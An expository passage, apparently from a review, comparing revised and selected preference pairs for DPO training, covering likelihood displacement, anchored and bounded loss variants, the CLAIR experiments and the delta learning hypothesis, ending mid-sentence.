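Recent pipelines exclude pairs that differ too much or too little. The pipeline in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, but discards the pair if their lengths differ by more than 100 words. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) describes a pipeline that requires a minimum gap in score and removes near-duplicates, which are pairs that score above 0.95 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order.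 The Apollo draft and its revision share 16 of 17 words and would score 0.94, so this filter would keep them. It would remove the pair if the same one-word correction were made in a response of more than 20 words.

### Better text and faults of approach

Pan and colleagues give another reason why contrast might help. In their analysis and experiments, the quality of the chosen responses mattered most and that of the rejected ones much less. A larger gap in quality helped mostly because it came with better chosen responses. Revision usually both improves the chosen response and makes the two responses more similar, so either change could explain good results from revised pairs.

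The results for SELF suggest that better text accounts for a large part of SPaR's advantage on IFEval. SELF trained Mistral-7B on refined responses without any rejected ones, and the model scored 74.0, against 68.0 for the better of the two self-judging methods. SPaR, which used pairs, scored only 1.5 points higher than SELF. On FollowBench, however, SELF did worse than both self-judging methods. Better text also can't explain the results on the two artificial tasks, because the chosen responses there were correct in both sets of pairs.

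Small edits are also limited because whatever the two responses share cancels or nearly cancels in the word-by-word calculation, so the pair teaches almost nothing about it. If a reviser corrects only the arithmetic in a solution that uses the wrong method, both responses still use that method, and training does nothing to discourage it. In the Apollo example, the revised pair can teach the model the right year, but only the second sample could teach it to mention the astronaut who stayed in orbit.

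*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates learning to choose a strategy from learning to carry it out. The first stage of training pairs the solution that has the best strategy, as the chosen response, with each of the alternatives. In the second stage, most pairs contain an original solution and a refined one that follows the same strategy, so the two differ in how well they carry it out. The stages are separate because, according to the paper, pairs with different strategies would otherwise use part of the training signal to rank inferior strategies.

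### Changing the instruction instead of the response

When an instruction has several requirements, a pair can be misleading even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose there are six requirements, A to F. The first response meets A, B, C and D, and the second meets D, E and F. The judge chooses the first because it meets four requirements and the second meets three. But only the rejected response meets E and F, so training on the pair also teaches the model to ignore them.

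Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* by rewriting the instruction. They replace E and F with their opposites, so that "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The first response now meets all six requirements and the second meets only D. Reversing A, B and C instead can give a second pair from the same two responses, with the second response as the chosen one.

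The researchers sampled five responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each turn of generated conversations. The table gives the trained models' average scores on two tests of how well they follow instructions over several turns.

| Training | SysBench | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 66.6 |
| DPO on ordinary pairs | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| Reverse Preference Optimization | 67.1 | 69.2 |

Reversal produced 20,000 pairs, compared with 5,000 for ordinary DPO. When both methods used 5,000 pairs, reversal still led by 3.7 points on SysBench. The method also adds a margin to the loss that grows with the number of requirements on which the responses differ. Without the margin, the SysBench average was 65.5, so most of the gain came from the reversed instructions.

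Revision can also reduce such conflicts, but less reliably. In 63% of ordinary pairs, the chosen response did at least as well as the rejected one on every requirement. The figure rose to 88% when GPT-4o-mini first refined the best of the five samples. But for instructions with five or more requirements, only 28% of the refined responses met all of them. Reversal reaches 100% if the evaluator has correctly identified which requirements each response meets and the reversals are sound. In a manual check of 500 reversals, 8.4% were unacceptable. One had turned "must end with an exclamation mark" into "must end with a period", which isn't the opposite. Another 2.4% of the requirements had no opposite, such as one that named high school girls as the audience.

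Reverse Preference Optimization makes every difference on the stated requirements favor the same response, but it doesn't make the two responses any more alike. Having more of these differences seems to help. With 5,000 pairs in each set, models trained on pairs that differed in one requirement met 80.9% of the requirements on SysBench, compared with 82.9% for pairs that differed in two and 83.2% for pairs that differed in three or more. Huang and colleagues suggest that an occasional error by the evaluator is less likely to reverse the order of a pair with a large gap.

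The method assumes that learning to follow a requirement is much like learning to follow its opposite. That is reasonable for length or format, but not for accuracy. In the Apollo example, reversing the requirement would produce an instruction to give the wrong year, and the draft would become the chosen response.

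## How training changes the probability of the chosen response

A preference pair can teach the target model the intended preference and still make it less likely to write the chosen response. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, which they define as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses when training lowers the loss. They trace it to pairs whose two responses are too similar, which seems to contradict the argument that the responses in a pair should differ as little as possible.

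### How the loss improves while both probabilities fall

The DPO loss can fall even when both responses become less probable. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 7, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474, even though the chosen response is now only 14% as probable as it was before training.

The lost probability goes to other responses, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 100%. If the chosen response started at 40% and the rejected one at 10%, they are now at about 5.4% and 0.01%. All other responses together have risen from 50% to nearly 95%, and the pair doesn't show which of them are good. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

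*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results from training GPT-2 Medium on 100 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen responses and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. Developers normally use far fewer passes, but the average for the chosen responses had already dropped by 33 at the hundredth pass.

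Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the logarithm makes it easier to change the rejected response's log-probability than the chosen response's. Raising the probability of a chosen response from 40% to 100% adds only 0.92 to its log-probability. Lowering the probability of a rejected response from 10% to 0.1% subtracts 4.6 from its log-probability, which can keep falling without limit. Training can therefore bring the loss close to zero just by making the rejected response less likely.

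That doesn't explain why displacement happens, only why the loss permits it, since the gradient for each pair also pushes the chosen response up. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared a single training step on one pair with a single step on a whole dataset. The step on one pair made the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, as intended, but the step on the whole dataset made many chosen responses less probable. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning, because an update for one response also changes the probabilities of related ones.

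### Displacement with one-word responses

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement doesn't require a large dataset or long responses. They asked models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. After supervised training, each DPO run used a single prompt, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. The table gives averages over up to ten runs with different prompts.

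| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen word's probability | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

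When the two words had opposite meanings, probability moved to other spellings of the chosen word, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it moved to words with different meanings.

A model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and has another list for each word in its vocabulary. To compute a word's raw score, it multiplies each number in the hidden embedding by the matching number in the word's list and adds the results. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's list, which also changes the scores of words outside the pair.

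In an invented example with two numbers per word, "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1), where a positive first number indicates negation. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2). If training moves the hidden embedding by half of that difference, the score of "No" stays the same, the score of "Never" falls by 2.5 and the score of "Yes" rises by 2. With starting probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, "No" falls to 29%, "Never" falls to 1% and "Yes" rises to 71%. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

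Training also adjusts the words' own lists, which pushes the chosen word's probability up, so whether that probability rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove that it falls faster the more the chosen word's list overlaps with the rejected word's.

A rival explanation is squeezing, in which lowering the rejected response's probability moves probability mainly to outputs that were already likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) treats squeezing as one of several ways DPO distorts probabilities. But Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen word never loses probability in the simple model, with a fixed hidden embedding, where other researchers first described squeezing. Squeezing alone therefore can't explain the falls in the table.

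The table makes displacement look more lasting than it was, because each fall is the largest between any two training steps, not the change from start to finish. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability for "Yes" was 0.87 above its starting value after 5 steps and still 0.18 above it after 100. When the same model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" gained 0.40 in the first 5 steps, but by step 25 nearly all the words that had gained most were variants of "no". Displacement can therefore arise in the simplest setting, but the shift to an opposite meaning was often brief.

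### A similarity score for whole responses

A longer response has a hidden embedding at every position. Razin and colleagues add these up and compare the totals in what they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of response $y$. The score is

$$\text{CHES}(y_c, y_r) = \langle H(y_c), H(y_r) \rangle - \lVert H(y_c) \rVert^2.$$

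The first term measures how much the two responses' totals overlap, and the second subtracts the chosen response's overlap with itself. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and two identical responses score zero. Computing the scores requires only one pass through the data and no training.

To test the CHES score, the researchers used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and took five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained models with DPO on each group separately. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose in groups with low scores and fell in groups with higher scores, always by more as the scores increased.

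They repeated the test with edit distance, because earlier in 2024 Pal and colleagues had linked displacement to small edits. Edit distance didn't predict displacement, and the chosen responses became more probable in nearly every group ranked by it. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences.

CHES is also sensitive to response length. The hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always overlap, so a longer rejected response adds more to the first term. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. The researchers therefore filtered pairs using a version of CHES that divides by the lengths of the responses.

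### When an AI judge's pairs are nearly identical

Razin and colleagues used judge-selected pairs to try to make two models refuse harmful requests more often. For each of about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses from the model being trained. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

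Both models already refused most of these requests, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. In one pair, both responses declined to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme and then offered other help in identical words, but after DPO the model wrote the email.

Training reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell similarly on prompts held out for testing. Safety was the only aim of this training, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the fall.

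Razin and colleagues trained their models unusually aggressively, which may have made the damage worse. They used the highest learning rate at which the loss remained stable, 25 times the starting rate that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used for the same Llama model. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they note that DPO often works well for general instruction following.

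They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, fewer than 20 in total. Training on these raised the refusal rate. The filter mostly removed pairs made up of two refusals or two compliant responses, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by discarding pairs whose two responses received the same label.

The researchers also tried keeping all the pairs and adding a term to the loss that rewards imitating the chosen response. This prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. The changes in log-probability for the Llama model show that the probability of the chosen responses is a poor guide to behaviour:

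| Training | Average change in the chosen responses' log-probability | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −48.1 | Fell to 33.4% |
| All pairs, with an imitation term | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Filtered pairs | −27.7 | Rose the most of the three |

The filtered pairs still caused displacement, but the lost probability evidently went to other refusals.

### Small edits and revised pairs

These results concern pairs that lack a useful difference. Two refusals may differ only in wording, so training a model to prefer one over the other teaches it nothing about safety. A harmful answer and its harmless revision, as in Constitutional AI, do differ in safety. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower CHES scores, although none of their pairs came from revision.

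A one-word correction is a harder case. The Apollo 11 draft and its revision differ in an important fact, but the model's hidden embeddings for them must be almost the same, so their CHES score would be close to zero. That is about the highest score possible for two responses whose summed embeddings are equally large.

The word-by-word calculation for that pair shows how displacement could occur. The revision's log-probability rose by only 0.13, so if the log-probability of the shared opening had fallen by a further 0.2, the revision would have become less probable than before training. The training loss would have been the same, because the opening appears in both responses and cancels out. Whether this does harm depends on what replaces the opening, and a paraphrase followed by the right year would be fine.

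Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement. This can be true even though edit distance predicts displacement poorly in UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback's responses came from different models that answered independently, so even its closest pairs will mostly differ by much more than one word. Edit distance may be a poor predictor among such pairs but still matter when a reviser changes a single digit.

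*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still attributes displacement to similarity, as judged by measures that depend on the model, which fits both findings. SPaR's loss also included a term that rewards imitating the chosen response, so some of the evidence for minimal contrast comes from training that guarded against displacement.

Selection can produce near-duplicates too. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found an UltraFeedback pair in which both responses were the single word "Female." That pair has no effect under DPO because the gradients for the two responses cancel. In another pair, the responses differed only in whether they described a character named Dan as the protagonist. Although there is almost nothing to learn from this pair, DPO still widens the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities.

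### Where each kind of pair starts

The two kinds of pair also differ in how probable their responses are before training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on 100 held-out pairs from each of the four datasets in their CLAIR study.

| Pairs | Chosen response at the start | Rejected response at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the target model, judged | Likely | Likely |
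| Two samples from other models, judged | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| CLAIR revisions | Unlikely | Likely |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer against the target model's | Unlikely | Likely |

DPO measures changes from these starting points, so the loss can be low even when the chosen response is still less probable than the rejected one. Suppose a revision starts at a log-probability of −300 and the draft at −200. If training moves them to −290 and −230, the implicit rewards are 1 and −3 and the loss is only 0.02, but the model still gives the draft a far higher probability. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that after training on CLAIR pairs, the revisions had higher rewards but the drafts still had higher probabilities.

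That isn't necessarily a failure, because the aim is to improve answers to new prompts, not to reproduce particular revisions. The curves for CLAIR and for GPT-4-turbo's own answers looked very similar, yet DPO on GPT-4-turbo's own answers made the model clearly worse on the study's main benchmark, while DPO on CLAIR pairs could improve it. The curves therefore don't show which differences are useful and which are irrelevant.

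### Losses that specify a direction

A fall in the chosen response's probability can be desirable. Suppose the target model usually writes answers that rate 9 out of 10, and a pair's chosen response rates 8 and its rejected response 6. Making the chosen response more likely would make the model worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

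They therefore proposed Anchored Preference Optimization, or APO, a family of losses that specify which way each probability should move. Let $r_c$ and $r_r$ be the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The two main versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r)$$

and

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_c) - \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response, using separate terms in the loss. It fits when the chosen response is better than what the target model would write, as with revisions by a stronger model. APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one more. It fits when the target model already writes better responses than the chosen one.

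APO-zero doesn't rule out displacement. In the opening example, where the rewards are −0.2 and −0.7, its loss also improves, from 0 to −0.12. But it changes how long the upward push on the chosen response lasts. In DPO, that push shrinks as the gap between the rewards widens, even if only the rejected response has moved. In APO-zero, it depends only on the chosen response's reward. If $r_c$ is −0.2 and $r_r$ has fallen to −5, DPO's weight on the chosen response has dropped from 0.5 at the start to 0.008, while APO-zero's has dropped only from 0.25 to 0.248.

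In APO-down, the first term of the loss lowers the probability of the chosen response and the second raises it. At the first step these effects cancel, so only the rejected response's probability changes directly. Once a gap opens between the chosen and rejected responses, the second term's effect weakens and the chosen response's probability falls.

On all four datasets, APO-zero led to the highest rewards for both responses and APO-down to the lowest. DPO began like APO-zero and then followed APO-down for the rest of training. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images and text, with the chosen response's reward under DPO rising briefly and then declining. DPO may therefore be a poor match for revisions by a stronger model, because it comes to resemble APO-down, which was designed for chosen responses that are worse than the target model's own. Consistent with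 this, APO-zero had the best benchmark results for CLAIR pairs, and APO-down had the best results for the pairs from mostly weaker models.

### Other changes to the loss

Several methods keep the form of DPO but make it harder to lower the loss while the probability of the chosen response falls. The table applies them to the opening example, in which the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 2 and that of the rejected response falls by 7. A negative number means that the loss still decreases.

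| Loss | What it changes | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | −0.22 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | Multiplies the rejected response's reward by $f$ | −0.19 |
| Bounded DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Limits the gain from lowering the rejected response | +0.07 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | Subtracts a penalty if the chosen response falls below its starting probability | +0.28 |
| DPO with imitation, weight 1 | Adds the chosen response's negative log-probability | +1.78 |

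The imitation term is the most direct remedy for displacement, but it can dominate training. Cho and colleagues calculate that when $\beta$ is 0.1 and the term's weight is 1, its push on the chosen response is at least 10 times as strong as DPO's. This ratio grows as DPO's push weakens. With a much smaller weight, the term no longer prevents displacement.

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty of $\lambda \max(0, -r_c)$ from the difference in rewards. Cho and colleagues object that a large enough fall in the rejected response's log-probability can still outweigh the penalty. In the example, it would have to fall by 17 instead of 7 for the loss to reach 0.474.

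Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its current and original values:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda \, \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1 - \lambda) \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x).$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half the original probability, so the rejected response can contribute at most 0.69 to the gap, however improbable it becomes. For a single pair, the researchers prove that the chosen response also keeps at least half its original probability if the loss falls at every step. Real training uses many pairs that affect one another, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

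*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for a remedy in DPO's derivation, by changing how it measures the distance between the target model and the reference model.

DPO-Shift weakens the downward push on the rejected response by multiplying it by a factor $f$ below 1, because that push often lowers the probability of the chosen response too. Using a Llama 3 8B model with only supervised training, Yang and colleagues calculated the effect of one training step for each pair in UltraFeedback's test set. The method would make the chosen response more probable than DPO would for 71% of the pairs, and would reduce the gap between the responses for 82%. Values of $f$ slightly below 1 keep most of the gap. Setting $f$ to 1.05 instead, which strengthens the push by only 5%, made the model produce unreadable text.

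With $f$ at 0.95, the trained model gave each token of the test set's chosen responses an average probability of about 22%, compared with 5% after DPO (geometric means calculated from the reported perplexities). The same setting did not improve scores on MT-Bench, where Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 with it and 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both. Three of the ten fixed values of $f$ beat DPO for Llama, with a best score of 6.74, but none did for Qwen. DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons with DPO, but there the judge also considered how close each answer was to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method that makes such answers more probable.

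## Selection and revision compared on the same prompts

The CLAIR study compared selection and revision on the same prompts, using the same target model and GPT-4-turbo as both judge and reviser. Revision produced the best single result, but its lead depended on the training loss, the test, and whether scores were taken from the best checkpoint or averaged across checkpoints.

### The design

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues drew 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and built four datasets for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

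| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Revision (CLAIR) | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer |
| On-policy selection | The one of two Llama samples that GPT-4-turbo preferred | The other sample |
| Off-policy selection | The higher-rated of two UltraFeedback responses from other models | The lower-rated one |
| Stronger answer | GPT-4-turbo's own answer, written without seeing Llama's | Llama's answer |

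The researchers trained Llama on each dataset with five losses. The first three were DPO, APO-zero and APO-down. The fourth, KTO-pair, works like APO-zero but pushes the two rewards to either side of a threshold that rises as the model moves away from the reference model. The fifth simply trains the model to imitate the chosen responses and ignores the rejected ones. Each of the 20 training runs made 18 passes through its data, and they saved and tested a checkpoint after every pass.

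Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, taken from existing benchmarks. GPT-3.5-turbo checks whether the model's answer matches the known one. Rankings of models on this test correlate at 0.96 with rankings from human votes. The researchers used two versions with different questions, from June and August 2024. Before training, Llama scored 41.5% on the June version, 17 points below GPT-4-turbo, and 40.5% on the August version.

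### The scores

The table gives the gain in points of each run's best checkpoint, with the average gain over all 18 checkpoints in brackets.

| Loss | Revision, June | On-policy selection, June | Revision, August | On-policy selection, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 (−1.68) | 4.00 (0.56) | 5.05 (2.77) | 5.20 (2.71) |
| KTO-pair | 2.15 (0.79) | 2.45 (−0.51) | 4.65 (2.92) | 5.05 (1.13) |
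| APO-zero | 7.65 (2.93) | 4.65 (0.02) | 5.95 (4.39) | 5.35 (2.19) |
| APO-down | −1.05 (−5.22) | 3.65 (1.60) | −1.20 (−3.61) | 4.25 (3.06) |
| Imitation | 0.65 (−0.91) | 0.65 (−0.91) | 2.70 (0.92) | 4.20 (2.55) |

The gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. It came from training with APO-zero, the only one of the four preference losses where the best checkpoint from revision beat the best one from selection. With DPO, selection was well ahead on the June questions and almost level with revision on the August ones. Training on revisions with APO-down made the model worse, which is expected because that loss lowers the probability of good text. The two June results for imitation are identical, including their standard deviations, which is probably an error in the paper.

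Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by test score overstates how good it is, much as choosing the best of $N$ samples by a judge's score does. The averages avoid this problem. With the loss that gave each dataset its highest average, revision leads by 2.93 to 1.60 in June and by 4.39 to 3.06 in August. Its lead is 1.3 points both times, compared with 3.0 and 0.6 for the best checkpoints.

Chance could account for part of the lead in June. The gap between two models depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If those were a quarter of the 988 questions in the June version, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a lead of 3.0 points would be just under two standard errors. The lead on the August questions makes pure chance less likely, but both tests used checkpoints from the same training runs.

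The gains were also uneven across subjects. Two thirds of the June questions come from three benchmarks: TriviaQA (factual questions), MMLU (exam questions) and DROP (reasoning about a passage). The table gives percentages for the best checkpoint for each dataset, and its last row is calculated from the paper's figures for the other benchmarks.

| Source of the questions | Number | Before training | Revision | On-policy selection |
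|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 267 | 34.3 | 49.2 | 42.4 |
| MMLU | 231 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 42.0 |
| DROP | 167 | 50.2 | 58.7 | 64.3 |
| All others | 323 | 41 | 51 | 42 |

TriviaQA alone contributed about 4 of revision's 7.65 points. A change in how Llama answers such questions is a more likely cause of much of the gain than facts learned from GPT-4-turbo's corrections. Off-policy pairs raised the TriviaQA score by 9.4 points, even though most of their chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama.

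### Selection did better on AlpacaEval

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers without a known correct answer to check them against. Because this test is expensive, they ran it only on the two checkpoints from each training run that scored best on MixEval-Hard, and averaged the results. On-policy selection gained the most with APO-down (7.6 points), and revision gained the most with APO-zero (5.1). Selection also gained more than revision when both used DPO (5.0 to 2.7) or APO-zero (5.5 to 5.1).

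The researchers give more weight to MixEval-Hard and question the length correction. If a model's answers are almost always longer than the baseline's, there is little evidence of how well it would do with shorter ones. They raise this concern about the model that imitated GPT-4-turbo's own answers, whose responses grew by 1,883 characters and whose win rate rose by 7.0 points. The concern doesn't explain selection's lead over revision, since with APO-zero, responses grew by 484 characters after selection and 520 after revision.

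Revision may help more on questions that have a right answer than on questions scored by a judge's preference. But the checkpoints were chosen for their MixEval-Hard scores, and a different choice could have changed the AlpacaEval results for either dataset.

### The same loss without pairing

Another experiment in the study gives a further reason for caution about the 7.65 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split every pair into two training examples, one labeled good and one labeled bad, and trained with an unpaired version of APO-zero. Since APO-zero has a separate term for each response, splitting the pairs leaves the total loss over a dataset unchanged, apart from a constant. The main change is that a pair's two responses no longer have to be in the same batch, the group of examples used in each training step.

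| Best gain | Revision, June | On-policy selection, June | Revision, August | On-policy selection, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO-zero, paired | 7.65 | 4.65 | 5.95 | 5.35 |
| APO-zero, unpaired | 1.40 | 4.35 | 3.20 | 5.60 |

Selection's results hardly changed, while revision lost most of its June gain and fell behind on both tests. One possible explanation is minimal contrast. When a draft and its revision are in the same batch, the effects of their shared words largely cancel within a single step. In separate batches, those words move the model in one direction at one step and in the opposite direction at a later step. Splitting the pairs may also have changed the number of training steps. Results may vary a good deal between runs, and the study reports only one run per setting, so it is unclear how much of the drop is noise.

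### What explains revision's lead

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the contrast within revised pairs was a major driver of performance. But revised pairs were only slightly more alike than pairs of Llama's own samples. The datasets also differed in GPT-4-turbo's role. For selection, it only judged which response in each pair was better, while for revision it wrote the whole chosen response and could add things that Llama didn't know.

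The stronger-answer dataset was meant to separate these two influences. The table groups three of the datasets by who wrote the chosen response and whether the writer worked from the rejected one. Its figures are the best gains with APO-zero in June and August.

| | Written from the rejected response | Written independently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response | Revision: 7.65 and 5.95 | Stronger answer: −1.70 and −4.85 |
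| Llama wrote the chosen response | Not tested | On-policy selection: 4.65 and 5.35 |

The top row rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that using a stronger model's text as the chosen answer is enough. The best DPO checkpoint trained on the stronger-answer pairs scored 5.0 points below the original model in June and 3.1 points below it in August.

The imitation results strengthen the case for contrast. In August, imitating GPT-4-turbo's own answers gained 5.05 points, while imitating its revisions gained 2.70. Its own answers were therefore better to imitate, but they gave far worse results when Llama's answers were added as the rejected responses. The problem must involve the differences between the chosen and rejected responses.

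GPT-4-turbo's ability may still have mattered, despite the result in the top row. Revision and on-policy selection are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both writer and method. Having Llama revise its own answers would fill the empty corner. Comparing those pairs with selection would show whether revision itself gives the advantage or whether it depends on a stronger writer. SPaR comes close to this test, because one base model both wrote and refined the responses, but it had first learned from GPT-4o-mini's corrections. Selection can also benefit from a stronger writer, as Tsai and colleagues found when they added GPT-4o's answers to the candidates.

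Word overlap doesn't explain the pattern by itself either. The off-policy pairs had even less overlap than the stronger-answer pairs, but DPO on them still improved the model by up to 1.1 points in June and 4.3 in August. The stronger-answer pairs differ from the off-policy pairs in that one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one. This is also true of the revised pairs, but the reviser kept much of Llama's text.

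The comparison used only one target model, one reviser and prompts from one dataset. It is unclear whether other groups have replicated it.

### Gains from weak, unrevised pairs

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, published in July 2025, also used pairs in which one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one, with no revision, and these pairs worked very well. The hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, called the delta, even if both are worse than what it would write itself.

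In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it averaged 81, because it had learned to write more headings and went far beyond the number in either response. After DPO on pairs in which both responses had three headings, the average stayed at about 6.

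The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and the prompts that Tülu 3's developers had used for preference tuning. The researchers replaced each pair of judged responses with one response from each of two small models of the same family, and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Pairs used for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after training |
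|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | Many models | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets did as well as Tülu 3's own, whose responses came from much stronger models. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels based on model size, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave 62.9. The paired responses differed substantially in wording and content. Their average embedding similarity, which measures likeness in meaning and is 1 for identical texts, was 0.115, almost the same as the 0.117 for Tülu 3's pairs.

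To see how large the gap in quality should be, the researchers paired seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 possible ways and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55 and then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the target model worse, and both responses became less probable during training. The researchers suspect that making both less probable is harmful when even the rejected responses are much better than the target model's own.

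They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a vector $\theta$, and the more closely it points in the same direction as the ideal vector $\theta^*$, the more accurate it is. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's moves it, on average, in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert \theta_c \rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert \theta_r \rVert}.$$

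The better teacher $\theta_c$ points closer to $\theta^*$ than $\theta_r$ does, so the difference $\theta_c - \theta_r$ points partly towards $\theta^*$ even if both teachers are poor. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which harm the student when they line up with its own errors. Randomly directed errors rarely line up when there are many dimensions. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

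### Reconciling the two results

Unrelated responses made the model worse in the CLAIR study and better in the delta-learning experiments. Part of the reason may be the starting model. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had never had preference tuning, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had, which left it less room to improve. In the delta-learning experiments, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average by only 0.4 points, and training it on UltraFeedback pairs from weaker models raised it by 0.6. Having less room to improve can explain small gains like these, but not the 5-point loss in the CLAIR study.

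Another difference is which model wrote the rejected responses. In the stronger-answer dataset, Llama wrote every rejected response, so training discouraged its whole way of writing, including its good habits. In the main delta-learning experiment, other models wrote both responses. He and colleagues' results also suggest that this difference matters, since their model ended up slightly worse than it started when its own responses were always the rejected ones.

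The last candidate is style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure how well a single irrelevant feature, such as bold text, predicts which response is the chosen one. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses that have the feature and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. Someone who looks only at this feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the two responses, picks the chosen one with probability

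$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

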